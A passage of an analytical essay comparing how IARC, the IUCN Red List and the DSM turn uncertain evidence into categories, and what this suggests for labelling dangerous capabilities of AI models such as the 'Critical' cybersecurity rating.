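| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 3, not classifiable |
| All other combinations | | | Group 3 |

"Probably" indicates stronger evidence than "possibly", but neither word has a numerical meaning. Group 2A does not mean, say, a 70% chance that the agent causes cancer. Group 3 is not a finding of safety, and often means that researchers have not done the necessary studies. If an agent is well studied and shows no sign of causing cancer, the working group may add a sentence saying so.

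In exceptional cases, the Working Group may choose a different category from the one the table gives, provided it explains why. Assigning the grades also takes a lot of judgement, since nobody has a formula for "reasonable confidence". But the table narrows the argument, because a critic of a classification has to say which grade or rule was wrong.

### Two ways into Group 1

In 2020 a Working Group put opium consumption in Group 1 on human evidence alone. IARC describes the evidence as one large study that followed people over time and several dozen that compared people who had cancer with people who did not, most of them from Iran. Many opium users also smoke tobacco, which causes several of the same cancers, so smoking could have explained the results. But the large study had detailed smoking histories, and its researchers could also look at opium users who had never smoked. Tests for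 traces of opium in the body confirmed that people's answers about their use were fairly accurate.

Cancer might also have led to opium use, because people took it for pain from undiagnosed tumours. The group judged that the researchers had dealt with this adequately. It graded the human evidence as sufficient for cancers of the lung, larynx and bladder, and limited for four others. Sufficient human evidence for one cancer is enough for Group 1, so the other two streams of evidence could not change the result. The weakness is that the group assessed each source of error separately and never calculated their possible combined effect. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that IARC also put gasoline in Group 1 on sufficient human evidence in 2025, for bladder cancer and a leukaemia in adults.

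PFOA reached Group 1 by the table's second row, with the human evidence graded only "limited". For kidney cancer, four studies found a link, but three of them drew on partly overlapping populations, and two other studies found no link overall. For testicular cancer, the Working Group did its own analysis, which is unusual. It compared the rates of testicle removal in Italian towns with the average level of PFOA in residents' blood and found a link, but a comparison of towns cannot show whether the men with cancer were the ones with the most PFOA. The human evidence had also been graded "limited" in 2014, so PFOA went up two categories without any change in that grade.

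The other two streams of evidence put PFOA in Group 1. In a well-run study, rats of both sexes that ate PFOA developed more tumours, which made the animal evidence sufficient. Studies of exposed people linked PFOA to weaker responses to vaccines, more infections, and changes in the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. The Working Group judged this to be strong evidence in humans of two key characteristics, immune suppression and epigenetic change. IARC had put ethylene oxide in Group 1 on the same basis in 1994, and neutron radiation in 2000.

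PFOS shows how much one grade can affect a classification. IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) gives it the same mechanistic grade as PFOA, for the same two reasons. But in the main animal study of PFOS, tumours increased only in female rats, so the animal evidence was limited and PFOS went into Group 2B. If the males had developed tumours too, the animal evidence could have been sufficient, and the table would then have put PFOS in Group 1, skipping 2A. That is a big jump for one result in rats, but anyone can see exactly why the two chemicals ended up so far apart, and a "holistic judgment" would not show that.

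The mechanistic route is the most disputed part of the system. The commentary *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* objects that IARC used the key characteristics as a checklist, without properly examining the quality of the studies or their relevance to human cancer. Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2022), in *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*, point out that the characteristics also contribute to diseases other than cancer, and that nobody has established how many of them an agent must show. This objection is serious, because a chemical can, for example, weaken the response to a vaccine without causing tumours. But to put an agent in Group 1 by this route, IARC also requires sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, which makes it less likely that the agent shows the characteristics without causing cancer.

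IARC's record is reassuring about the human route. By 2012, new Working Groups had re-examined the more than 100 agents then in Group 1 and confirmed all but one, a type of human papillomavirus. Those groups worked for the same agency under much the same rules, but the separate US *Report on Carcinogens* puts largely the same agents in its top category. Most of the Group 1 agents had sufficient human evidence, so confirming them did little to test the mechanistic route.

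Taking animal evidence seriously has better support. In 1983, participants at a workshop in Oxford discussed ten agents that caused cancer in animals but for which the evidence in people was unconvincing. They expected the human evidence for most of the ten to remain unconvincing. Forty years later, there was sufficient evidence that three of them, including formaldehyde, cause cancer in humans, and limited evidence for four more.

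### Processed meat and tobacco

A Group 1 label is therefore a fairly dependable sign that an agent can cause cancer, but it does not measure how much cancer the agent causes. In October 2015, IARC put processed meat, such as bacon, ham and hot dogs, in Group 1, the same category as tobacco smoke (IARC, 2015). Its 22-member Working Group considered more than 800 studies of red and processed meat and found sufficient evidence that processed meat causes colorectal cancer. It put red meat in Group 2A, based on limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence.

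The experts estimated that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily, about one hot dog, raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. If 50 in every 1,000 people would otherwise get the disease, an 18% increase means 59 would. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to The Nutrition Source's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*. Worldwide, diets high in processed meat accounted for about 34,000 cancer deaths a year, and tobacco accounted for about a million.

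IARC's press release gave the 18% figure and quoted the head of the Monographs programme as saying that the risk to an individual "remains small". People were still confused, and three days later WHO had to explain that it was not telling them to stop eating meat altogether (Medical Xpress, 2015). WHO also says in *Cancer*, a page of questions and answers, that sharing a category with tobacco and asbestos does not make processed meat equally dangerous. The need for so much explanation suggests that the label itself may be partly to blame for the confusion.

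### Aspartame

In 2023 two WHO-linked bodies announced findings on the same day about aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. IARC put it in Group 2B. JECFA, a committee that advises the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on food additives, kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.8 grams a day for a 70-kilogram person (IARC and JECFA, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, 2023).

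The findings are compatible because IARC and JECFA were answering different questions. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, all three streams of IARC's evidence were limited, and under the table that combination gives Group 2B. The human evidence concerned liver cancer, and the studies used consumption of artificially sweetened drinks as a stand-in for aspartame intake. So IARC had found a credible link that it could not confirm. JECFA assessed how much aspartame people can safely consume. Ireland's food regulator, FSAI (2023), reported that JECFA found no convincing evidence of harm from eating or drinking it, and so had no reason to lower the limit.

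Shoppers would learn more from JECFA's answer, which gives them a number they can act on, than from "possibly carcinogenic", which worries them without indicating a dose. IARC's answer is more useful to researchers, who can see from it that better studies of liver cancer would be worth doing.

### Do the labels mislead?

*Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* (López-Lázaro, 2025), by a pharmacologist at the University of Seville, proposed new names for the groups. Group 1 would become "agents that increase cancer risk in humans", and Groups 2A and 2B would become agents that "probably" or "possibly" do so. Group 3 would be "agents with insufficient or no evidence for cancer risk in humans". The entry for solar radiation would become "excessive solar radiation", and certain medicines would have "beneficial under certain conditions" after their names.

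Part of the argument is about the word "causes". IARC has concluded that working as a firefighter causes mesothelioma, a rare cancer. About 7 in 10,000 people in the general population get mesothelioma during their lives, compared with about 14 in 10,000 firefighters. López-Lázaro objects that the job does not cause the disease in the other 9,986 firefighters. This is true, but most smokers never get lung cancer either, and few people object to saying that smoking causes it. If the doubling is real, firefighting leads to about seven extra cases in every 10,000 firefighters, so it is reasonable to say that it causes mesothelioma.

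The complaint about dose and context is stronger. IARC puts sunlight in Group 1 without saying how much is harmful, although people need some of it to make vitamin D. López-Lázaro suggests that the label has probably led many people to avoid the sun and cites studies in which sun avoiders lived 0.6 to 2.1 years less than people with the most exposure. Those studies cannot show that IARC's label changed anyone's behaviour, and the difference may arise because people in poor health spend less time outdoors. A label can also do good. After IARC put tanning devices in Group 1 in 2009, several governments restricted them, and a later analysis of many studies found that tanning device use fell significantly.

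The new names would not solve the main problem. Tobacco and processed meat would still share a category, because both increase the risk of cancer. The word "risk" might even make the problem worse by suggesting that the list measures the size of the danger. IARC also could not call an exposure "excessive" without working out how much is too much, which is a risk assessment.

Doe and colleagues go further and would have the categories measure a chemical's potency and how it causes cancer. In animal tests, the potency of carcinogens varies by a factor of about ten million. Doe and colleagues would divide them into three bands by the daily dose at which effects begin: below 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, from 1 to 100, and above 100. They combine the band with whether the chemical damages DNA directly, speeds up some other stage of cancer, or promotes cancer only by poisoning tissue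 first. A potent chemical that damages DNA, such as the mould toxin aflatoxin B1, goes into Category A and gets the strictest controls, while a weak one that acts only by poisoning tissue goes into Category C.

Categories based on potency and mechanism would be more useful than IARC's groups to someone deciding how strictly to control a chemical. But they would not show how strong the evidence is, so a reader could not tell a chemical with decades of human studies behind it from one with a few experiments in rats. One of the ten scientists behind the proposal works for Syngenta, a pesticide maker, though that does not make the reasoning wrong.

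IARC's defenders reply that someone has to identify a hazard before anyone can estimate the risk. Risk assessment normally has four steps: identifying the hazard, working out how the effect changes with dose, measuring people's exposure, and combining the results into an estimate. In 2015 scientists from several fields defended the programme in the commentary *IARC Monographs*, which calls hazard evaluation an "essential step" towards controlling carcinogens. They examined the recent criticisms, found them "unconvincing", and added that disagreement by individual scientists is not evidence that the process has failed.

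The defence is right about the order of the steps, but it depends on somebody taking the other three, which may not happen before a chemical is banned. According to Doe and colleagues, the EU's own classification of a chemical as a carcinogen automatically makes it a "substance of very high concern", which can lead to a ban without a full assessment of the risk. The replacement may be a less-studied chemical that turns out to be worse.

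### What a label for an AI model could say

A label for an AI model could convey how sure the assessors are that a dangerous capability exists, how much harm the capability could do, or how likely harm is when people use the model with its safeguards in place. A single scale cannot convey all three. Suppose one model can certainly help with minor fraud, and another might be able to help create a pandemic virus. The first ranks higher on certainty and the second on severity, so ranking them in a single list discards some of what the assessors know.

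OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which it applied to Astra, is mainly a measure of severity, since it describes attacks on well-protected systems. It is much less informative about certainty, because OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. "Critical" could therefore mean that testers watched the model carry out such attacks, or that they failed to show that it couldn't.

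Astra's label does not show that the evidence was mixed. In IARC's terms, the evidence looks "sufficient" for the browser and the operating system that testers saw the model break into, but closer to "limited" for the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition.

The "Critical" label also doesn't indicate how likely a model is to cause harm in use. Astra kept the label when OpenAI released it with safeguards. Astra's refusal rate for harmful requests in tests doesn't give the probability of harm either, because that also depends on how many people attack the model, how often they try, and what the monitors catch.

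OpenAI published most of this information alongside the label, much as IARC published the 18% figure alongside "carcinogenic". The meat episode suggests that the public will remember the label anyway. Separate ratings for certainty, severity and likelihood would help a regulator decide whether to ask the company for more tests or for better safeguards. They would also be clumsier, and newspapers would probably quote the most alarming one.

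## How does the Red List turn uncertain numbers into a category?

Unlike IARC's categories, which depend on how experts grade a body of studies, the Red List's threatened categories depend on numbers, such as how many adults of a species remain and how fast the population is falling. Assessors compare these numbers with fixed thresholds, which IUCN (2012) applies to all living things except micro-organisms. The comparison is easy, but assessors very rarely have good data for the whole of a species' range, so they need rules for dealing with uncertain numbers.

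### The five criteria

The three threatened categories are Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. A species qualifies for a category if it meets that category's threshold under any one of five criteria, lettered A to E. In this section, "adults" means individuals capable of reproducing.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Population decline over 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | At least 30% | At least 50% | At least 80% |
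| A. The same, if the causes are understood, reversible and over | At least 50% | At least 70% | At least 90% |
| B. Small range: total extent | Under 20,000 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 100 km² |
| B. Small range: area occupied | Under 2,000 km² | Under 500 km² | Under 10 km² |
| C. Small and declining population | Under 10,000 adults | Under 2,500 adults | Under 250 adults |
| D. Very small population | Under 1,000 adults | Under 250 adults | Under 50 adults |
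| E. Modelled probability of extinction | At least 10% within 100 years | At least 20% within 20 years or five generations | At least 50% within 10 years or three generations |

Under criterion B, a species must have a small range and meet two of three further conditions: its population is fragmented or lives in very few places, it is still declining, or its numbers or range fluctuate wildly. Criterion C requires a continuing decline. A species can meet this at the Endangered level by losing at least 20% of its population within five years or two generations. Criterion D has a second route to Vulnerable, for species confined to so few sites that a single event could quickly bring them close to extinction. For criterion E, researchers build a mathematical model of the species' births, deaths and threats and use it to calculate how likely the species is to die out.

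These thresholds have not changed since 2001. In its guidelines for assessors, IUCN (2024) accepts that they are subjective, but it had practical reasons for some of them. It raised the lowest threshold for decline from 20% to 30% because assessors had trouble telling a real 20% decline from an ordinary fluctuation. It set the highest at 90% because, with a higher threshold, a species might go extinct before anyone could list it. It also wanted each category to contain a useful share of species, rather than have nearly all of them fall into one.

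### An invented parrot

Suppose a species of forest parrot has a generation length of eight years, so criterion A covers the past 24 years. Surveys suggest the species had 14,000 to 16,000 adults at the start of that period and has 6,100 to 7,700 now. The smallest decline consistent with these figures is from 14,000 to 7,700, or 45%. The largest is from 16,000 to 6,100, or 62%. Loggers are still clearing the forest.

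Under criterion A, a 45% decline would make the parrot Vulnerable and a 62% decline would make it Endangered. Under criterion C it is Vulnerable, because it is still declining and has between 2,500 and 10,000 adults. Its range is too large for criterion B, it has too many adults for D, and nobody has built the model that E requires. So the parrot is threatened under any interpretation of the surveys, and the only doubt is whether it is Vulnerable or Endangered.

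How assessors settle this depends partly on their attitude to uncertainty, which IUCN divides into two settings. One is "dispute tolerance", or how readily they discard extreme values. If one expert believed the parrot had declined by 85%, keeping that estimate would make Critically Endangered plausible too. IUCN recommends keeping the whole range in most cases, but assessors may drop a value that reflects an expert's bias.

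"Risk tolerance" is how much evidence assessors want before they call a species threatened. Assessors with a very low risk tolerance list a species as threatened unless it is highly likely to be safe, while those with a very high one do so only on strong evidence. IUCN suggests a setting of 0.40 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly on the cautious side of the middle.

The method comes from *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, by Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues. The software that applies it uses fuzzy arithmetic, a way of calculating with ranges. In a simplified version, assessors start at the largest plausible decline, 62%, and move towards the smallest, 45%, by the fraction given by the risk tolerance. A setting of 0.40 gives a decline of about 55%, and 0.49 gives about 54%, so the parrot is Endangered at either setting. Assessors would need a setting above about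 0.7 to call it Vulnerable.

The guidelines also contain a simpler, precautionary rule, which is to choose the higher category if the plausible values span two. Both approaches give Endangered for the parrot, but they can produce different results. If the decline were between 35% and 52%, the simple rule would still give Endangered, while a risk tolerance of 0.45 would give a decline of about 44%, which is Vulnerable. Two careful assessors could therefore follow the guidelines and list the same species differently.

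The published list shows a single category, but IUCN also tells assessors to record in the supporting documents the range of plausible categories and their own attitude to risk. For the global list, IUCN wants assessors to apply the same risk tolerance to every species, regardless of its economic importance or the cost of saving it. This is a good rule because without it, assessors could make a valuable timber tree look safer by demanding more evidence for it than for other trees.

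A judgement about causes can matter more than the uncertainty in the surveys. If the loggers had left and the forest were growing back, the higher thresholds under criterion A would apply. The parrot would then be Vulnerable at most, and a 45% decline would not make it threatened. It would no longer qualify under criterion C either, because the decline would have stopped.

A species' category also depends on the kind of evidence assessors have. IUCN ranks information from "observed", such as a full count, down through "estimated" and "inferred" to "suspected". If assessors had no counts of the parrot and judged its decline from the loss of forest, the decline would be only "suspected". A suspected decline can be used under criterion A, but criterion C requires better evidence. Disagreements about data can lead to formal challenges, as with the long-tailed macaque, a monkey used in medical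 research.

### Why the highest category counts

The parrot met the thresholds for Vulnerable under two criteria and for Endangered under one, so it counted as Endangered, the highest category it met. Under this rule, a large population does not offset a rapid collapse. IUCN compares the rule to the way emergency doctors concentrate on a patient's worst symptom.

Having several criteria also lets assessors work with whatever data they have. For many fishes, invertebrates and plants, nobody has counted the population, but researchers may know where the species lives and what is happening to its habitat. Criterion B, which needs no population count, is the most widely used of the five, according to *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026).

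The drawback is that each criterion can flag a safe species by mistake, so testing a species against all five makes a false alarm more likely than testing it against one. The policy makes sense if missing a threatened species is worse than listing a safe one, as IUCN believes.

### Ten years or three generations

The thresholds are the same for a mouse and a whale, but assessors measure the decline over three generations or ten years, whichever is longer. A generation is the average age of the parents of newborns. For a mouse with a generation of one year, the period is ten years, and for a whale with a generation of 25 years, it is 75.

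Suppose that both populations fall by 2% a year. The mouse population loses about 18% in its ten years, which is below the threshold for Vulnerable. The whale population loses about 78% in 75 years, which makes it Endangered and almost Critically Endangered. The difference is reasonable because hunters can kill whales as quickly as mice, but whales take far longer to replace their losses. Akçakaya and colleagues argue that using one fixed period for all species, as others have proposed, would underestimate the risk to long-lived ones. They are right about this, although most of them belong to the IUCN commission responsible for the criteria and so are defending their own system.

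Even for long-lived species, assessors can't project a decline more than 100 years into the future, because forecasts beyond that are too unreliable.

### Data Deficient

If the data are so poor that any category is plausible, assessors put the species in a separate category, Data Deficient. Species that nobody has assessed are labeled Not Evaluated, so readers can tell them apart from species that experts examined without reaching a conclusion.

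Neither label means that a species is safe. IUCN warns against treating such species "as if they were non-threatened" and suggests that it may be appropriate to give them as much attention as threatened ones. This is only advice, however, and IUCN acknowledges in its guidelines that a Data Deficient species is a less obvious target for conservation work, even if its needs are great.

IUCN therefore discourages assessors from using the Data Deficient category freely. If a frog species lives in one forest and loggers have cleared most of it, assessors can infer that the species is threatened without counting the frogs. The share of Data Deficient species on the list rose at first but has fallen for the past decade. Akçakaya and colleagues attribute the decline to better data and guidance.

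### Do different assessors agree?

Two people applying the same fixed thresholds can reach different categories, because each still has to estimate the numbers. Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005), in *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols*, gave 18 assessors identical information about 13 species and had them classify each species under IUCN's system and two American ones. Several species were rated anywhere from low risk to high risk, depending on the assessor. Agreement was 50–70% for the highest risk category, 20–40% for the lowest, and poor for the categories in between.

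The assessors had the same files, so the differences must have come from how they read them. Using numbers therefore did not remove the need for judgement. Regan and colleagues recommended training, formal methods for handling uncertainty, and agreement among several assessors.

Assessors can agree and still pick out the wrong species, so researchers have also tested the criteria on species whose fate is known. *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction* (Keith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) used 18 pairs of birds and mammals, each with one species that had died out and one that had survived. The study tested whether eight assessors, using systems for ranking extinction risk, would rank the extinct species in each pair as the more endangered one.

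Individual assessors again varied substantially. Performance improved when the researchers accounted for uncertainty in the estimates and combined the assessors' views. The rankings then matched the outcome in 70–80% of pairs and contradicted it in 10–20%. Random guessing would produce about as many contradictions as matches, so the systems clearly did better than chance. But 18 pairs is a small sample, and a single assessor could have done much worse than the group.

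### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon was once the most abundant bird in North America, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon* (Stanton, 2014) examines whether the Red List criteria would have given a warning in time.

Nobody kept good records of the pigeon's numbers, so Stanton built 6,000 computer models of its population between 1800 and 1900. The models combined different assumptions about the bird's biology, commercial hunting, the loss of forest and disturbance at nesting colonies. Stanton ran each model 1,000 times, with random variation between runs. In 467 of the models, the population fell to 1,000 females in at least one run. Stanton then applied the criteria to each simulated year in all 467,000 runs of those models, using only information from that year and earlier. The pigeon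 died out before the end of the simulation in 21,297 of those runs.

In those 21,297 runs, the pigeon spent an average of 43 years in a threatened category before it died out. By 1855, ten years after commercial hunting began in the models, it qualified as threatened in more than 90% of runs. It almost always qualified because of its rate of decline, under criterion A. Criterion C, for small and declining populations, applied in only 50 runs, just before extinction.

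The passenger pigeon shows why meeting a single criterion should be enough to list a species as threatened. A system that averaged decline with population size would have underrated the pigeon's risk because its flocks were enormous. People still make this mistake. In 2006 US officials decided not to protect the cerulean warbler under the Endangered Species Act despite its long decline, partly because it was still fairly common.

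The study has two important limitations. Stanton assumed accurate yearly counts of the pigeons, which nobody made. The criteria also flagged the pigeon in about two thirds of the runs in which it survived. Since there were far more of those runs, only about one in fifteen flagged runs ended in extinction by 1900. That ratio depends on which scenarios Stanton chose to model, so it is not the Red List's real rate of false alarms. Not all of these alarms were mistakes, because under criterion E a Vulnerable species may have only a 10% chance of dying out within a century. Most Vulnerable species should therefore survive even if assessors classify them perfectly.

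### Simulated species

Other researchers have simulated whole sets of species. They run a computer model of each population, work out its Red List category at an early stage, and then check whether it dies out. Akçakaya and colleagues describe two such studies, both on climate change, in which the species that went extinct had met the criteria for being threatened long before.

These tests can include thousands of extinctions, which tests on real species can't. But the simulated populations follow the same theory of population growth and decline that IUCN used to design the criteria. If the theory is wrong about some kinds of species, the simulations will be wrong about them too.

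Brook et al. (2000) provide stronger evidence on this point because they used real populations. For each of 21 long-term field studies, they used the first half of the data to build models of the kind criterion E requires, then compared the forecasts with the second half. The predicted risk of decline closely matched what happened. This supports the models' forecasts of decline, although most declines do not end in extinction.

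### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Waiting to see which species die out is a poor way to check the Red List's categories, because a warning may lead people to act, and their action may prevent the extinction. In 1988 the Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon, was Critically Endangered, with about eight pairs left. By 1994 there were at least 56 pairs, an increase that IUCN attributes to a ban on hunting. The kestrel's recovery does not show that the 1988 category was wrong.

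Such forecasts are sometimes called self-defeating predictions. They create a problem for a classification body, because it can explain away every false alarm by saying that its warning worked. That will sometimes be true, but in other cases the species would have survived without the warning.

Researchers can try to separate the two cases. *How many bird extinctions have we prevented* considered bird species that survived from 1994 to 2004 and received help against a major threat. To be included, a species needed an estimated population of under 100, or of under 200 with a decline of more than 80% over ten years or three generations. Some of these species would plausibly have died out without help, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the conclusion still depends on expert judgement.

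The problem affects false alarms much more than misses. If a species dies out soon after assessors list it as Least Concern, that counts against the list, because the listing gave nobody a reason to intervene. The best evidence about false alarms comes from cases like the passenger pigeon, where there was no official warning that could have changed the outcome.

The same will be true of AI. If OpenAI's Astra never contributes to a disaster, its safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to warrant its "Critical" label. But if a model that its developer rated harmless causes a disaster, the rating was probably wrong.

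### Could AI thresholds work this way?

An AI authority could write its thresholds in a similar form. A model might reach the top level for cyberattacks if it broke into a stated number of well-protected systems, took over a simulated company network without help, or raised the success rate of novice hackers by a stated amount in a controlled trial. Any one result would be enough, so a developer could not offset it with good results on the other two tests. A stated number would also be harder to dispute than the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition.

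The authority would have to fix the test conditions too, because a model usually does better with more time and better tools. IUCN has the same problem when people measure a species' range on a finer grid than the rules specify but still apply the official thresholds. Each additional test would also bring more false alarms, so the authority should add one only if it could reveal a danger the others might miss.

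A category for insufficient evidence would be especially useful because outsiders could then distinguish abilities that testers had seen from those they had merely failed to rule out. But it would need stronger consequences than the Red List's Data Deficient category has. If it carried no duties, a company could avoid safeguards by testing its models badly. One solution would be to require the safeguards of the higher level until better tests settled the question.

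The authority could also publish the range of plausible levels for each model and set one risk tolerance for all companies, rather than letting each company decide how much doubt to accept.

Assessors could test whether the thresholds work by applying them to models from 2023 or 2024, using only what was known before release, and checking whether the models that criminals later used in serious attacks were rated higher than the rest. They would have to adjust for popularity, since a model with a hundred million users will be used in more crimes than an obscure one. They would also have few severe cases to study.

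Testing whether assessors agree would be much easier. An authority could give a dozen of them the same file on a set of models, as Regan and colleagues did with species, and compare the results. The test would not require a disaster to have happened, and the authority could run it before the thresholds had legal force. If the assessors disagreed as much as Regan's did, the authority would know it needed panels and better training before it relied on the labels.

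The analogy between species and AI systems is weakest on what the numbers mean. A species dies out when its population falls to zero, and biologists understand why small populations are fragile. One bad winter, for example, can kill every remaining animal. *What are the best correlates of predicted extinction risk?* (2004) compared 16 factors in 45 kinds of vertebrates and found that population size and trend were the best guides to how soon models predicted extinction.

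Benchmark scores have no comparable link to catastrophe. A model with a perfect score may never do serious harm if nobody able and willing to misuse it gets access, while a lower-scoring model might do great harm by supplying the one step that a skilled attacker lacked. Akçakaya and colleagues expect any new measure for the Red List to have both a causal explanation and a statistical association with extinction over the next 10 to 100 years. Some AI tests could meet the first condition, since a model that breaks into a hardened computer in a test could plausibly do so in an attack. None can meet the second, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the association. An authority could set a threshold at 80% on a benchmark, but it could not work out what probability of catastrophe that score represented.

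## What does psychiatry teach about categories that no test can confirm?

Psychiatrists have a similar problem. Biologists eventually learn whether a species died out, but no blood test or brain scan can confirm that someone has major depression. The DSM therefore defines most disorders by what patients report and clinicians observe. A typical definition lists symptoms and requires that a patient have a minimum number of them for a minimum time, and that they cause significant distress or interfere with ordinary life.

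### Five symptoms out of nine

For major depression the minimum duration is two weeks, and the list in DSM-5, as *Depression sum-scores don’t add up* gives it, has nine symptoms:

1. Depressed mood
2. Much less interest or pleasure in things
3. A change in weight or appetite, up or down
4. Sleeping too little or too much
5. Restlessness or slowed movement
6. Tiredness
7. Feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
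8. Trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. Recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A patient must have at least five of the nine symptoms, including at least one of the first two, the core symptoms. There are 256 combinations of five or more symptoms (126 with five, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine). Of these, 29 include neither core symptom (21 with five, 7 with six and 1 with seven), which leaves 227 ways to qualify.

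Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, cite a study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients that found 170 of the 227 symptom combinations that qualify as major depression. Several symptoms cover two different complaints, such as sleeping too little or too much, and counting these separately raises the number of combinations to as many as 10,377. Two patients can both have major depression with no complaint in common. One might be sad, tired and restless, sleep badly and lose weight, while the other might lose interest in everything, feel worthless, move slowly, sleep all day and gain weight.

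The DSM lets clinicians add a "specifier" to a diagnosis to pick out more similar patients. The melancholic specifier, for example, is for people who have lost almost all pleasure or whose mood does not lift when something good happens. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues tested whether it picks out more similar patients, using data from a large treatment trial. The 1,053 melancholic patients had 646 different symptom profiles between them, and the 1,443 other depressed patients had 891. That is about six profiles for every ten patients in both groups, so the melancholic patients were no more alike than the others.

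A diagnosis can be sound even when patients' symptoms vary. People with pneumonia have different symptoms too, but a doctor can check their lungs for infection. Nobody has found a comparable test for depression, so nobody can be sure that the 227 combinations of symptoms that qualify for the diagnosis are all the same illness.

There is little evidence for the minimum of five symptoms either. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition, explained that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who recalls the remark in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), contrasts this minimum with the thresholds for high blood pressure, which doctors choose to manage the risk of heart disease. Aftab accepts a best guess as a starting point but wants the manual to identify which thresholds are guesses.

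### Agreement beyond chance

Reliability is how consistently different assessors classify the same case. Validity is how well a category corresponds to something real and predicts what it should. Two nurses with thermometers will nearly always agree on who has a fever, so "fever" is a reliable category. But it is a poor diagnosis, because flu, malaria and an infected wound can all cause a fever and need different treatments.

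A category must be reliable to stay valid, though reliability alone doesn't make it valid. If clinicians disagree about which patients have a disorder, researchers cannot find out how people with that disorder respond to a drug. This is why the APA tested the draft criteria for DSM-5 on real patients at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that researchers screened patients as they came to the clinics and sampled them to include enough people with the rarer disorders. They then assigned each patient at random to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The researchers included patients with several disorders or confusing symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

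The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. If they chose at random, they would both say yes to about 9 patients and both say no to about 49, and so agree on 58. If they agree on 70, that is 12 more than chance out of a possible 42, which gives a kappa of 0.29. That is close to what the trials found for major depression. To reach the trials' figure for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the two would have to agree on 86.

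| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Range between sites | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 | Very good |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | One site | Good |
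| Major depression, adults | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, adults | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 | Unacceptable |

Depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, so its poor score was a shock. The criteria had not changed since the previous edition, which rules out bad redrafting as the cause. The researchers attribute the score to most patients having more than one problem. One clinician might record four disorders in a traumatised, sad, anxious man who drinks too much, while another might decide that PTSD explains all his symptoms. They would agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses, including depression.

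PTSD also had an easier test. Both of its test sites included veterans' hospitals, and more than 40% of the patients there had the disorder, so the clinicians saw it often. They might agree less in an ordinary clinic. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, although both used the same criteria. Reliability depends on who uses a definition and where, as well as on how clearly it is written.

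### How much agreement is enough?

Before the results came out, the statistician Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 team argued that psychiatrists should expect a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6, and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be "acceptable". They pointed to other branches of medicine, where kappa was between 0.36 and 0.60 for doctors judging anaemia from the inner eyelid, and between 0.07 and 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

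Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that psychiatric researchers had long treated agreement below 0.4 as poor. In their DSM-III trials, Spitzer and Williams had called agreement good only above 0.7, and their overall result was 0.66. Of the 23 results from the DSM-5 trials, 14 were good or very good by the new standard, but only the one for major neurocognitive disorder was good by the DSM-III standard.

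The DSM-5 team replied that the DSM-III trials had produced inflated scores. Clinicians in those trials had picked their own patients, and nobody had checked that they kept their opinions from each other. The samples were tiny, and four of the perfect scores were each based on three patients or fewer. The criticism is fair, and the newer trials deserve more trust because they were stricter. But an agreement score of 0.28 is still not a good result. A patient with that diagnosis has reason to want a second opinion, and the researchers concede that one assessment may not be enough for some disorders.

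The trials did not decide what went into the manual. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for persistently angry children, scored 0.25 overall and only 0.06 at one site, but it is still in DSM-5. The APA reasonably weighed other research too, but readers cannot tell from the manual which diagnoses did badly in the trials.

### The biological challenge

The case for the DSM is that even an imperfect common language is worth having. Before 1980 psychiatrists had several conflicting theories of mental illness and little data to help them choose between them. DSM-III set the theories aside and described each disorder in explicit terms. A researcher in Toronto could then recruit roughly the same kind of patients as one in Houston, and each could check the other's findings.

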